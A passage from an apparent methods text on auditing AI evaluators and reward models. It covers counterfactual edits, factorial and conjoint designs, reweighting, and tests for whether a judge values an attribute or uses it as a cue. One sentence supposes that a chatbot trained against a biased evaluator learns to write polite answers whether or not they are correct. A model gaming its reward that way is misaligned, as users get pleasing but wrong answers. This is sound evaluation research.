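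The solution is unique only if the table of shifts, called the shift matrix, has full column rank, meaning that no attribute's column is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many edits as attributes. If the second edit added two units of detail and two of length and raised the score by 1, its equation would be twice the first. Effects of 0.5 for detail and 0 for length would fit both equations, as would 0 and 0.5, or 0.6 and −0.1. Undoing the first edit as the second edit would not help either, because it shifts both attributes by −1. In both cases, the attributes are aliased across the edits, as they can be across a collection of texts.

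Rewriting itself can have a column, with a 1 for every edit that a language model makes. Suppose adding politeness raises the score by 0.7 and removing it lowers the score by 0.3:

politeness + rewriting = 0.7

−politeness + rewriting = −0.3

Politeness then raises the score by 0.5, and rewriting itself raises it by 0.2. An analyst who only tested rewrites that add politeness would have attributed the full 0.7 to politeness. Like RATE, this calculation assumes that rewriting has the same effect whether it adds or removes politeness.

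Estimates can be imprecise even with full rank. If each score change in the first table has an independent standard error of 0.02, the standard errors are 0.02 for the effect of length and about 0.03 for the effect of detail. If the second edit instead shifts detail by 1 and length by 0.9, the two edits differ by only 0.1 units of length. The analyst then has to divide the difference between the two score changes by 0.1, which raises the standard error for length to 0.28.

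When attributes interact, the effect of changing one depends on the starting text. In the earlier example of detail and length, padding the short answer lowered its score by 1 and adding facts raised it by 3, so the equations put the effect of detail at 4. This is correct at 100 words, but at 50 words the same facts added only 1 point. Measuring this difference, which the two equations don't capture, requires a detailed 50-word answer, which the analyst may have to write from scratch.

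When an edit also changes an unmeasured attribute, the resulting error can spread from one estimated effect to another. Suppose the words-only edit also makes the answer repetitive, which lowers the score by 0.2 points. The true effect of length is then 0.1 instead of −0.1, and that of detail is 0.4 instead of 0.6. The analyst gets the sign of the length effect wrong and overstates the detail effect, even though the edit that adds facts was measured correctly. The tripled answers in Hu and colleagues' experiment have this problem.

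Errors in the labels matter if they are systematic. Random errors mostly disappear when the analyst averages the shifts over many texts before solving the equations. But suppose the words-only edit adds 0.2 units of detail that the labeller misses. The correct equations are then:

detail + length = 0.5

0.2 × detail + length = −0.1

The solution is 0.75 for detail and −0.25 for length. Using more texts would not correct the original estimates of 0.6 for detail and −0.1 for length. A language model that labels longer answers as more detailed would cause a similar error in the other direction. Using the evaluator as the labeller could also build its biases into the shifts.

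### Checks on a set of edits

The analyst should first confirm that the edit changed only the intended attribute, by labelling both versions without revealing which is the original. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure for edits that change the gender of a person in a text. A language model judges each rewrite, seeing only the input text, the rewrite and the target. Automatic checks then confirm, among other things, that the text changed, that its gender markers agree with the edit and that its word count is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. A 100-word text could therefore grow to 130 words, which is too much if the evaluator is sensitive to length. Recording the exact change lets the analyst include it in the shift matrix.

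The editor in that procedure may also declare an edit infeasible. Without that option, it can produce unnatural text. When Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the question after two rewrites asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Dropping infeasible cases improves the edits but changes the mix of texts to which the estimate applies, so the analyst should report how many were dropped and of what kind. The decision to drop a case should not depend on the evaluator's score, because keeping only the edits that moved the score as expected would guarantee an effect.

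A neutral paraphrase shows how much the evaluator responds to rewording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model under test changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They recommend paraphrases that alter about the same share of the text as the edit under study. In a reanalysis of an earlier medical study using this comparison, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect of the intended change. The method still detected a clear gender bias when the task was to classify people's occupations from their biographies.

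A rate of changed answers counts changes in both directions, so random sensitivity to wording inflates it. Random rises and falls mostly cancel in an average score difference, but a paraphrase that improves most texts still raises the average. The analyst should therefore compare the average change from the edit with that from the paraphrase, not just with zero.

Rewriting the text back is another check for side effects. If the first rewrite had none, the scores should return to their original distribution. If they do not, something else changed. Matching scores do not rule out side effects, however, because the second rewrite may have undone them. In the criminal justice example, the reward returned almost exactly to its starting value even though the negative version had changed the answer's meaning. Someone therefore also has to read a sample of the intermediate versions, looking especially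 for lost facts and reversed claims.

The analyst can also repeat the edits with a different rewriting model and differently worded instructions. If the estimates disagree, at least one set of edits has side effects, or the instructions define the attribute differently. Agreement is weaker evidence that the edits have no side effects, since most language models probably share habits such as correcting typos.

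When combining edits, the analyst should leave at least one type of edit out of the equations and use the estimated effects to predict its result. If the effects are 0.6 per unit of detail and −0.1 per unit of length, an edit that adds one unit of detail and three of length should raise the score by 0.3. If the score falls instead, and the gap between the predicted and observed change is too large to be noise, then either the effects are not additive, the edit changed something unmeasured, or the labels are wrong.

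## Building texts in which attributes vary independently

Editing existing texts shows how an evaluator responds to a change in those texts. To find out whether the effect is the same in other kinds of text, the analyst can choose combinations of attributes in advance and write texts for each one. In this factorial design, each level of an attribute occurs equally often with every combination of the others, which makes the chosen attributes uncorrelated and guarantees overlap between them.

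### Sixteen kinds of answer

Suppose an analyst is interested in length (about 100 or 200 words), detail (three facts or eight), politeness (plain or polite) and correctness (a wrong or a right conclusion). Two levels of four attributes give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of answer. A hypothetical evaluator gives them these scores:

| | Wrong, plain | Wrong, polite | Correct, plain | Correct, polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
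| Few facts, short | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Few facts, long | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Many facts, short | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Many facts, long | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

The main effect of an attribute is the average score of the eight kinds of answer with its higher level minus the average of the eight with its lower level. Correct answers average 6.25 and wrong ones 2.25, so the main effect of correctness is 4. The same calculation gives 1.5 for detail, 1 for politeness and −0.5 for length. Each is the attribute's isolated effect in a mix where all combinations of the other attributes are equally common.

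The table also shows which attributes interact. Detail raises the score by 2.5 points on average when the answer is correct (from 5 to 7.5) but by only 0.5 when it is wrong (from 2 to 2.5). Statisticians usually report half the difference between these effects, which is 1 here, so that they can calculate an interaction the same way as a main effect. They code the higher level of each attribute as +1 and the lower as −1, multiply the codes for detail and correctness, and compare the eight kinds whose product is +1 (average 4.75) with the eight whose product is −1 (average 3.75). Length and detail also interact, by 0.5, because padding lowers the score by 1 point when the answer has few facts and has no effect when it has many. All the other interactions are zero.

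An analyst who changed one attribute at a time could miss much of this. Adding detail to the short, plain, wrong answer with few facts leaves the score at 2, so detail would seem not to matter. This method also needs more texts. In the factorial design, each main effect compares eight of the 16 texts with the other eight. To get the same precision by changing one attribute at a time, the analyst would need eight starting texts and eight more for each of the four attributes, or 40 in total.

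### Writing only half of the kinds

The number of kinds of text doubles with each additional attribute, so ten attributes give 1,024. Someone has to write and check these texts, even if calls to the evaluator are cheap. A fractional factorial design uses only some of the kinds, chosen so that the attributes remain uncorrelated.

With four attributes, the analyst can write eight kinds by combining length, detail and politeness freely and setting the code for correctness to the product of the other three:

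| Length | Detail | Politeness | Correctness (product) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (−1) | Few (−1) | Plain (−1) | Wrong (−1) | 2 |
| Long (+1) | Few (−1) | Plain (−1) | Correct (+1) | 4 |
| Short (−1) | Many (+1) | Plain (−1) | Correct (+1) | 7 |
| Long (+1) | Many (+1) | Plain (−1) | Wrong (−1) | 2 |
| Short (−1) | Few (−1) | Polite (+1) | Correct (+1) | 6 |
| Long (+1) | Few (−1) | Polite (+1) | Wrong (−1) | 2 |
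| Short (−1) | Many (+1) | Polite (+1) | Wrong (−1) | 3 |
| Long (+1) | Many (+1) | Polite (+1) | Correct (+1) | 8 |

The main effects are the same as before. For example, the four correct answers average 6.25 and the four wrong ones 2.25. But the smaller design has a cost, because some effects are now aliased:

| Effect | Aliased with |
|---|---|
| Each main effect | The interaction of the other three attributes |
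| Length × detail | Politeness × correctness |
| Length × politeness | Detail × correctness |
| Length × correctness | Detail × politeness |

In these eight texts, the product of the codes for detail and correctness always equals the product of the codes for length and politeness, so the analyst can't tell which pair produced the interaction of 1. Writing more texts of the same eight kinds doesn't help, because both explanations still fit the scores equally well.

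The half design estimated the main effects correctly only because this evaluator has no three-way interactions. Suppose it also gave a 2-point bonus to every long, detailed, polite answer, whether or not it is correct. In the full design, the estimated effect of correctness would still be 4, because one correct and one wrong answer would get the bonus. In the half design, the only such answer is correct, so the estimate would rise to 4.5.

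Three-way interactions are often small, so this design is reasonable for finding large main effects. It is a poor choice for learning how attributes combine. If a result is ambiguous and the evaluator is still available, the analyst can write the eight missing kinds of text to complete the full design.

### Drawing combinations at random

When attributes have many levels, even a fraction of the combinations can be too many to write. Conjoint analysis, which marketing researchers have used since the early 1970s, asks people to rate or choose between hypothetical products or people described by several attributes. Researchers traditionally used a small, systematically selected set of descriptions and often assumed that the attributes did not interact. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto's *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014) instead draws the attributes at random and shows that researchers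 can then estimate the average effect of each without that assumption.

In one experiment, 311 people judged pairs of imaginary US presidential candidates. Six attributes, such as religion and profession, had six levels each, and gender and military service had two, giving 186,624 possible candidates. The participants rated only 3,466 of them, which left almost no data for comparing two specific candidates. But the researchers could compare all the candidates who had attended an Ivy League university with all those who had no degree, because attributes were assigned at random and the two groups therefore had similar mixes of everything else. The Ivy League candidates scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.02.

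Hainmueller and colleagues call this quantity the average marginal component effect. If t₁ and t₀ are two levels of an attribute, b is a combination of all the others, and p(b) is the share of that combination, then:

average marginal component effect = Σ_b [Y(t₁, b) − Y(t₀, b)] p(b)

This is again the isolated effect, where p(b) is the distribution of the other content. When people choose between two candidates, b also includes the other candidate's attributes. If the researchers draw the attribute independently of everything else, the difference in means is an unbiased estimate of this effect.

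They define an interaction in the same way, as the difference between an attribute's average effects at two levels of another attribute. In a second experiment, participants decided which of two immigrants to admit to the United States. Being a doctor instead of a janitor raised the probability of admission by 0.22 for immigrants with no plans to look for work, but by 0.07 for those who already had a contract with an employer. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. If the estimates are independent, their difference of 0.15 has a standard error of roughly 0.08, which is weak evidence of an interaction. An analyst studying an evaluator also needs more data for interactions than for main effects, but can get it by writing more texts.

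Their method assumes that earlier choices don't affect later ones and that the order of the candidates doesn't matter. They found no clear violation of either assumption in the immigration experiment. With a language-model evaluator, the analyst can make each comparison in a separate call, so that earlier choices can't affect later ones, and average over both orders to account for position effects.

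### How the average depends on the other attributes

The average marginal component effect, like any isolated effect, depends on the mix of other attributes. In the table of 16 kinds, detail adds 2.5 points to correct answers and 0.5 to wrong ones. Its average effect is therefore 1.5 points if half of the answers are correct and 2.3 points if 90% are.

Hainmueller and colleagues recommend making all combinations equally common unless there is a good reason to use another mix. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), reviewed conjoint studies published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% used this uniform distribution, which they argue can give too much weight to unrealistic combinations.

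The main example de la Cuesta and colleagues use is an experiment by Ono and Burden on whether voters discriminate against women. Two thirds of the experiment's imaginary Republican candidates were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 real Republican legislators whom de la Cuesta and colleagues examined. Under the uniform distribution, being a woman changed a congressional candidate's chance of winning support by −0.09 percentage points, but this near-zero average concealed effects in opposite directions. The effect was −1.98 points when they gave the other attributes the distribution found among real Republicans in Congress, and +5.69 points when they used the distribution found among Democrats.

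These two figures come from experiments simulated with a model fitted to the original responses, so their fairly narrow confidence intervals describe the precision a new experiment could achieve. When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the original data directly, they got a similar estimate for Democrats, 6.17 points, but with much greater uncertainty. For congressional and presidential candidates combined, the direct estimates were −2.87 for the Republican mix and 2.84 for the Democratic one, and both intervals included zero. The example shows that the mix can matter, but the sizes of the effects are less certain.

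The difference between two averages depends on both the evaluator and the mix:

difference = Σ_b [Y(t₁, b) − Y(t₀, b)] [p_real(b) − p_uniform(b)]

If the attribute's effect is the same for every b, changing the distribution of b doesn't change the estimate. This was roughly the case for presidential candidates, where the effect of being a woman was negative under all three distributions. If the effect varies with b, many small interactions can together change the estimate. For congressional candidates, party explained less than 20% of the gap between the uniform and Democratic estimates, and other attributes explained the rest.

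An attribute's effect can also depend on how much other information appears with it. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed a study by Peterson in which voters always saw a candidate's party and a varying number of other facts. Sharing the voter's party raised a candidate's support by about 62 percentage points when each other fact had a 20% chance of appearing, and by about 38 points when each had an 80% chance. Similarly, politeness could affect an evaluator more in a short answer with few other merits than in a full one.

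With human participants, the average also combines people who disagree. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, defend the average as a meaningful summary of individual preferences under any distribution of attributes. The same issue arises with a panel of judges, but not with a single evaluator. With one evaluator and a modest number of kinds of text, the analyst can avoid much of the difficulty by publishing the score for each kind, so that readers can calculate the average for any mix.

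### Writing many texts of each kind

In a typical conjoint experiment, the attributes are entries in a table, so a researcher can change a candidate's age from 52 to 60 without changing any other entry. But the politeness of an answer depends on its wording, which also affects other attributes. A design that makes the four chosen attributes uncorrelated with each other therefore doesn't make them independent of attributes that nobody chose.

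With one text of each kind, some of these other attributes will differ between the groups by chance. If the scores of texts of the same kind have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of a main effect is 0.5 with one text of each kind (16 in total) and 0.1 with 25 of each kind (400 in total). The analyst should also write all 16 kinds for the same questions, so that question difficulty affects every kind equally.

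Fong and Grimmer used many texts per condition in an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong. They tested whether support rose when people learned of a commitment the United States had made to Hong Kong in a 1992 law. They wrote seven types of argument, including this commitment, the protesters' bravery and the security threat from China. Each participant read one message combining two or three arguments and then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the United States should help the protesters.

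There were 100 versions of the commitment argument alone. They differed in whether they named the law, how they described the commitment, how they gave its date, and whether they said it protected Hong Kong's freedom, autonomy, right to govern itself, or a combination of these. Combined with the different versions of the other arguments, they made 555,660 messages possible. The number of arguments per message also varied, because if every message had contained exactly three, adding the commitment would always have meant leaving out another argument.

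They ran the experiment twice. The table gives the estimated effect of the commitment, with standard errors in parentheses.

| | December 2019 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,983 | 2,072 |
| Effect of the commitment | 5.23 (1.74) | 2.68 (1.23) |
| Effect after adjusting for dates | 4.74 (1.83) | 2.54 (1.16) |

The effect was statistically significant in both runs, while none of the other six arguments had a clear effect in either. The second estimate is about half the first, but the difference of 2.55 has a standard error of about 2.1 and could be due to chance.

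In the first run, every message with three arguments included the commitment, so a simple comparison would have confounded the commitment with the length of the message. The regression adjusts for the other six arguments, which removes the confounding if the arguments' effects are additive. In the second run, Fong and Grimmer varied the number of arguments independently of the commitment. Even a factorial design can therefore contain an accidental correlation, so an analyst should calculate the correlations among all recorded attributes before sending any texts to the evaluator.

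Having many versions also let Fong and Grimmer check, after the experiment, whether the commitment worked by mentioning dates around 1990, which could remind readers of a time when American power was greater (last row of the table). Messages with such dates were more likely to include the commitment, by 24 percentage points in the first run and 22 in the second. But some versions of the commitment said only that the law had passed "some time ago", and some other arguments mentioned dates, so Fong and Grimmer could adjust for dates. The effect hardly changed. If every version of the commitment had included a date and no other argument had, they would have needed a new experiment.

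An analyst can build answers for an evaluator from interchangeable parts. Ten polite openings and ten polite closings give 100 polite versions of the same facts. Correctness and detail stay the same, but the openings and closings add words. The plain versions therefore need neutral openings and closings of about the same length, so that politeness doesn't vary with length.

### Setting correctness against style

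A factorial design also works when a judge compares answers in pairs. Suppose an analyst writes a correct and a wrong answer to each question, both in a plain and in an elaborate style. The judge then compares every correct version with every wrong one:

| Style of the correct answer | Style of the wrong answer | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 85% |
| Elaborate | Elaborate | 85% |
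| Elaborate | Plain | 95% |
| Plain | Elaborate | 63% |

In the Bradley–Terry model, these percentages correspond to rewards of about 1.7 for correctness and 1.2 for elaboration. The two are identifiable because both styles of an answer share one quality term, as in paired rendering. The judge responds more to correctness than to style, but style still strongly affects how often the judge makes mistakes.

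Existing pairs of answers could easily hide which attributes a judge responds to. If the correct answer is nearly always the more elaborate one, the judge will choose correctly about 95% of the time, but a judge that responds only to elaboration could do equally well. Pairs in which the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is elaborate distinguish between these judges. For a similar reason, Xu and colleagues kept elaboration nearly uncorrelated with the number of true statements in their test answers, and Arnaudo and colleagues gave their synthetic cover letters nearly uncorrelated attributes.

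### Impossible and unusual combinations

Some combinations can't be written. Nobody can fit eight facts and an explanation into ten words. Suppose the analyst adds ten-word answers to the correct, plain answers from the table of 16 kinds:

| | 10 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few facts | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Many facts | Impossible | 7 | 7 |

The answers with many facts average 7 and those with few facts average 4, a difference of 3. But only the group with few facts includes ten-word answers, which score badly. At the two lengths where an answer can have either many or few facts, having many adds 2 points at one length and 3 at the other, an average of 2.5. The effect of going from 10 to 100 words is defined only for answers with few facts.

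Hainmueller and colleagues used the same approach in the immigration experiment. They allowed immigrants to be doctors or research scientists only if they had at least two years of college. They calculated the effect of having little education only for occupations open to immigrants at every level of education, so the resulting average does not measure how education affects attitudes to doctors.

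The analyst could instead define detail as the number of facts per 100 words, which is easier to combine with different lengths. But at a fixed density, a 200-word answer has twice as many facts as a 100-word one, so the effect of length now includes the effect of adding facts. Correctness also needs a careful definition. If one false fact makes an answer wrong, the error is a third of an answer with three facts but an eighth of an answer with eight. Putting the error in the conclusion makes errors more comparable across answers.

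Other combinations are unusual but possible, such as a long, polite and detailed answer with a wrong conclusion. Hainmueller and colleagues advise researchers to keep such cases, because separating the effects of two attributes requires breaking the correlation between them. They worried that atypical profiles might make participants lose interest, so they compared participants who had seen few, some or many atypical immigrant profiles. The estimated effects were similar in all three groups.

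When an evaluator scores each text in a separate call, earlier texts can't affect its scores, but the oddness of a single text may. For example, the evaluator may treat extreme politeness in a short factual answer as sarcasm. The analyst can check for this by comparing the effect of politeness in usual and unusual kinds of text. A difference doesn't prove that oddness is the cause, because the effect of politeness may depend on the text's length for other reasons.

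### Brunswik's objection

Brunswik wanted experiments to keep natural correlations, so he would have objected to varying attributes independently. His objection also applies to evaluators, because developers train them on texts in which detail, length and correctness tend to go together. Scores for texts that separate these attributes may therefore be a poor guide to how an evaluator treats ordinary texts.

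The objection is strongest when the aim is to predict scores in use. Suppose that in some collection 80% of the detailed answers and 20% of the answers with few facts are correct, and that length and politeness are evenly mixed. Under the evaluator with 16 scores, the detailed answers average 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 6.5, and the others average 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. Detailed answers in this collection therefore score 3.9 points higher on average. The factorial design gives a main effect of only 1.5 for detail, which would be misleading as a prediction of that difference.

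However, the analyst needs the 1.5 figure to learn what the evaluator responds to. Adding facts to answers without correcting their conclusions would raise their scores by about 1.5, not 3.9. The natural correlation between detail and correctness comes from the collection and gives the analyst no information about the evaluator.

The factorial scores can also answer the question about prediction. The calculation does this by combining the scores for each kind with how often that kind occurs in the collection. A natural collection cannot always provide the factorial scores, because it may contain no examples of some kinds. Unusual kinds can also become more common. For example, a chatbot trained to earn high scores from this evaluator might learn to write more polite answers whether or not they are correct.

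Part of Brunswik's objection remains, because the prediction works only if constructed texts get the same scores as natural texts of the same kind. Answers assembled from interchangeable openings, facts and closings may read differently from anything people or chatbots normally write. The analyst can check whether the scores match by having the evaluator score some natural texts of each kind. If natural long, wrong answers average 4 and constructed ones average 2, the two sets differ in something that affects the evaluator's scores and that the analyst has not recorded.

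De la Cuesta and colleagues propose a compromise called mixed randomization, in which the researcher varies the attribute under study evenly and draws all the others together from their real distribution. To study politeness, an analyst could take natural combinations of length, detail and correctness and write a polite and a plain answer for each. This breaks only the correlations that involve politeness and isolates its effect for the natural mix of the other three attributes.

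### Selecting or reweighting existing texts

If writing new texts is too expensive, or the evaluator is no longer available, the analyst can try to select existing texts in which the attributes are uncorrelated. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 40 were long and correct, 10 long and wrong, 10 short and correct, and 40 short and wrong. Keeping ten of each kind removes the correlation between length and correctness but discards 60 answers.

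Alternatively, the analyst can keep all 100 and use the earlier propensity weights, 1.25 for the common kinds and 5 for the rare ones, which make all four kinds count equally. The effective sample size measures how much information remains. De la Cuesta and colleagues calculate it with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, in which w is the weight of each observation:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

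Here it is 200² / 625 = 64, so the weighted answers provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. This is better than the 40 answers left after selection, but both methods lose a great deal when the correlation is strong. For two attributes that each occur in half of the texts and have correlation r, reweighting N texts leaves N(1 − r²), and selecting equal numbers leaves N(1 − r):

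| Correlation | Effective sample size of 1,000 texts after reweighting | Texts left after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 640 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 10 |

The losses also grow with the number of attributes. Suppose four attributes, each either high or low, have pairwise correlations of 0.6 because they all depend on whether the writer is good or bad. Each combination of two high and two low attributes then makes up only 1% of the texts. Reweighting 1,000 texts so that all 16 combinations count equally leaves an effective sample of 317, while selecting equal numbers of each combination leaves 160 texts. Reweighting cannot make up for a combination that is missing altogether.

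Errors in the labels can leave length correlated with true correctness even after selection or reweighting has removed its correlation with the correctness label. Suppose that 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong answers in the example are mislabelled. Because most long answers are correct, 31% of the long answers labelled wrong are really correct, compared with only 3% of the short ones. Among the answers labelled correct, 97% of the long ones and 69% of the short ones are really correct. Evaluator A, which rewards only correctness, would therefore appear to reward length by 0.28 points after selection or reweighting.

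When analysts write the texts, they decide which conclusions are wrong, so mistakes about correctness should be rarer. They can also write the same kinds of text for every question. In an existing collection, the long wrong answers may come mostly from hard questions or from one chatbot that writes long answers, and balancing length against correctness doesn't remove differences in difficulty or source. Existing texts are still useful for a first estimate, particularly when the collection is large and the correlations are moderate. Analysts can also use them to find the rare kinds, which would be the most valuable to write.

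## From measured effects to the evaluator's criteria

An analyst who had measured the effect of every attribute on an evaluator's scores, without error and in every kind of text, could predict any score. But two evaluators can give identical scores for different reasons, and their scores may diverge once someone changes the instructions, retrains the evaluators or gives them new information.

### Valuing length and using it as a cue

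Evaluator D gives 1 point for every 100 words. Evaluator E gives 0.2 points for every estimated fact, and it estimates the number of facts by dividing the word count by 20. A 200-word answer gets 2 points from D. It also gets 2 points from E, which estimates that it contains 10 facts. The two evaluators give every text the same score, however many facts it contains. Even a perfect factorial design would therefore measure the same effects for both, 1 point per 100 words and nothing for additional facts.

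D values length, while E values detail and uses length as a cue to it. Here, an evaluator values an attribute if its score follows its own estimate of that attribute, and it uses a second attribute as a cue if that second attribute changes the estimate. A developer who wants scores to reflect detail could repair E by helping it count facts, but this would not repair D.

To tell them apart, the analyst can ask the evaluator in a separate call which of two answers is more detailed. If it picks the more detailed answer but still scores by length, it is probably not using length as a cue to detail. This assumes that its estimate of detail is the same when it scores as when it is asked directly. If it wrongly picks the longer answer, the result is ambiguous, because D might also make that mistake without using its estimate of detail in its scores. The same limit applies to the attribute labels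 in the study by Cao and colleagues, which show what a judge detects when asked.

The analyst can also look for texts in which length misleads about detail and another cue reveals it. No text can do this for E as described, because E ignores everything except length. A more flexible version of E might use length only when it has nothing better. Suppose the analyst attaches a short note to each answer that gives the number of facts:

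| Answer | Score from D | Score from E without the note | Score from E with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, 10 facts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 300 words, 5 facts | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The note reverses E's ranking and leaves D's unchanged. This test assumes that the evaluator treats the note as true and that the note does not change the evaluator's criteria. The note might change them by prompting the evaluator to score by the number of facts. If the scores do not change, the evaluator may be scoring by length, or it may have ignored the note.

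An analyst with access to the model's weights can look for an estimate of detail in its internal state. Because D could also contain such an estimate without using it, the analyst then has to alter the estimate and check whether the score changes with it. This test assumes that the alteration changes nothing else that affects the score.

The same issue arises with people's ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from chatbots with how they rated 29,347 answers. People who gave an attribute more priority favored answers from chatbots that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a text measure designed to capture it. Someone can therefore value informativeness without preferring the features that an analyst counts as informative. However, the perceptions were averaged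 for each chatbot, so they do not show how anyone perceived a particular answer.

### Recognising a cue without using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether a model that can identify relevant information also uses it. They constructed 500 fictional situations and gave 13 language models 48 separate requests about each. In the main test, two sources make conflicting reports. One source's earlier reports were right 7 times out of 8, and the other's 4 times out of 8. The models had to say which source has the better record in one request and which report to accept in another.

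To measure influence, the researchers swapped the two records and changed nothing else. The effect is the percentage of the time a model chooses a report when its source has the better record, minus the percentage when its source has the worse one. The table gives results for seven models on the 300 most tightly controlled worlds.

| Model | Identifies the better source | Effect of swapping the records (percentage points) |
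|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All seven models could nearly always identify the better source, but the effect on their choices ranged from nothing to complete reversal. Mistakes in identification do not explain the small effects. When the researchers kept only the worlds in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both times, the effect on its choices was still 0.7 points. That model responded much more to the order of the reports, favoring the second one by 43.7 points.

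A zero in the table doesn't prove that the record had no influence, because the Qwen models always gave their most likely answer. A record that made one report slightly more likely to be chosen, without changing which report won, would still have produced a zero. Recognition also covers several abilities. Qwen3.5-27B could rank unequal records, but it never recognised that two equal records were equal, and it recalled both records exactly in only 54.5% of cases. Similarly, a judge that can identify the more detailed of two answers may be able to estimate only roughly how detailed each one is.

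The researchers then tried to make three Qwen models use the records more. They added different material to the prompt, none of which contained new evidence. The table shows the effect of swapping the records for two of the models, across all 500 worlds.

| Material added | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated | 25.6 | 13.6 |
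| The same facts, organised by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a rule for weighing evidence | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating facts that the models could already identify made those facts matter more, and providing a rule for using them had an even larger effect. The third model, Qwen3.5-9B, hardly responded to the records under any condition.

These results complicate the test with a note about the number of facts. If the note changes the scores, detail may already have been a criterion but been poorly estimated, or the note may have made it a criterion. Adding irrelevant text of the same length, as in the second row, controls for length but not for the second possibility. The analyst can partly address that possibility by asking the evaluator to estimate detail without the note. If the estimates are already accurate, the note probably changed how much they count toward the scores.

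### Information that the answers do not use

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what language models represent internally with the answers they give. The study covered six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. To find out what a model represents, Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's internal state.

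One task used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half written by guests and half by people who had never stayed at the hotel. The models had to say whether each review was genuine. The table shows the percentage of the time each method would rank a random genuine review above a random fake one. These percentages are converted from the paper's sensitivity measure. Random guessing would give 50%.

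| Method | Correctly ranked pairs |
|---|---|
| Probes on the models' internal states | 96–98% |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 96% |
| The models' own answers | 50–73% |

Laubrock also used Brunswik's lens model to regress the answers of four of the models on 15 features of the reviews. After post-training, all four treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although this feature had almost no correlation with whether a review was genuine (0.03). Their answers did not depend on the rate of first-person pronouns, which was the most valid single cue (−0.33).

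The question was about authenticity, so these models may have used length as a poor cue to it. Their answers alone therefore do not show that they value length or detail. A general tendency to give favorable answers about long texts could also produce the same results. Asking for the probability that a review is fake could help separate these explanations. A model that uses length as a cue to authenticity should give long reviews a low probability, while one that favors long texts whatever the question might give them a high one. The regression also cannot separate length from detail, because the features are correlated.

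The gap between the probes and the answers also needs careful interpretation, because the probes learned from labelled reviews while the models answered without any examples. A model can represent pronoun use without having information that pronoun use distinguishes fake reviews from genuine ones. Laubrock also warns that a probe shows only that information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. Shifting the models' internal states along the direction that separates genuine from fake reviews changed their answers no more than shifts in control directions did.

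Swapping internal components between two versions of a model gives more direct evidence of what the model uses. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied cues such as a suggested answer in a multiple-choice question. The researchers took two versions of a model and swapped the attention components, which move information between positions in the text, in six middle layers. The swap moved each version's response to the suggestion most of the way to the other's. This suggests that much of the difference between the versions lies in those components, but the tests used only two pairs of models and small sets of questions. The same approach could show whether a reward model's response to length passes through an internal estimate of detail, if the analyst can find that estimate and change it separately.

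### Weights depend on scale and range

Even when it is clear which attributes an evaluator values, their relative importance is not a single fact. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point per 100 words and 0.5 points per fact. Analysts often compare attributes by the effect of one standard deviation, which depends on how much each attribute varies in the collection:

| Collection | Standard deviation of length | Standard deviation of facts | Effect of length | Effect of facts |
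|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 words | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 50 words | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Length is twice as important as facts in the first collection and a quarter as important in the second, although the evaluator is the same. Using the original units doesn't show which matters more, because there is no natural way to decide how many words are equivalent to one fact. Lamparth and colleagues similarly treat the weights of the best linear summary of a reward model as a property of the reward model, the list of features and the collection of texts together.

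A claim about importance is clearer when it compares specific changes, as in "Correcting the conclusion raises the score by 4 points, and adding five facts raises it by 1.5." This claim has the same meaning in any collection of texts, provided the effects don't depend on the rest of the text.

### Averages across texts and prompts

An average effect can hide a criterion as well as exaggerate it. Suppose a judge adds a point to a long answer when the user asks for a tutorial and subtracts a point when the user asks for a one-line reply. If the two requests are equally common, the average effect of length is zero, even though length affects the score in every case. A better description of the criterion might be whether the answer has the length the user asked for.

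Zhang and colleagues found a less clear-cut example in GPT-5.4. The order of the reports changed its choices by 13.8 points on average, but by only 1.7 points when the event happened early and by 26.0 points when it happened late. The average is therefore a poor estimate of the effect in either case.

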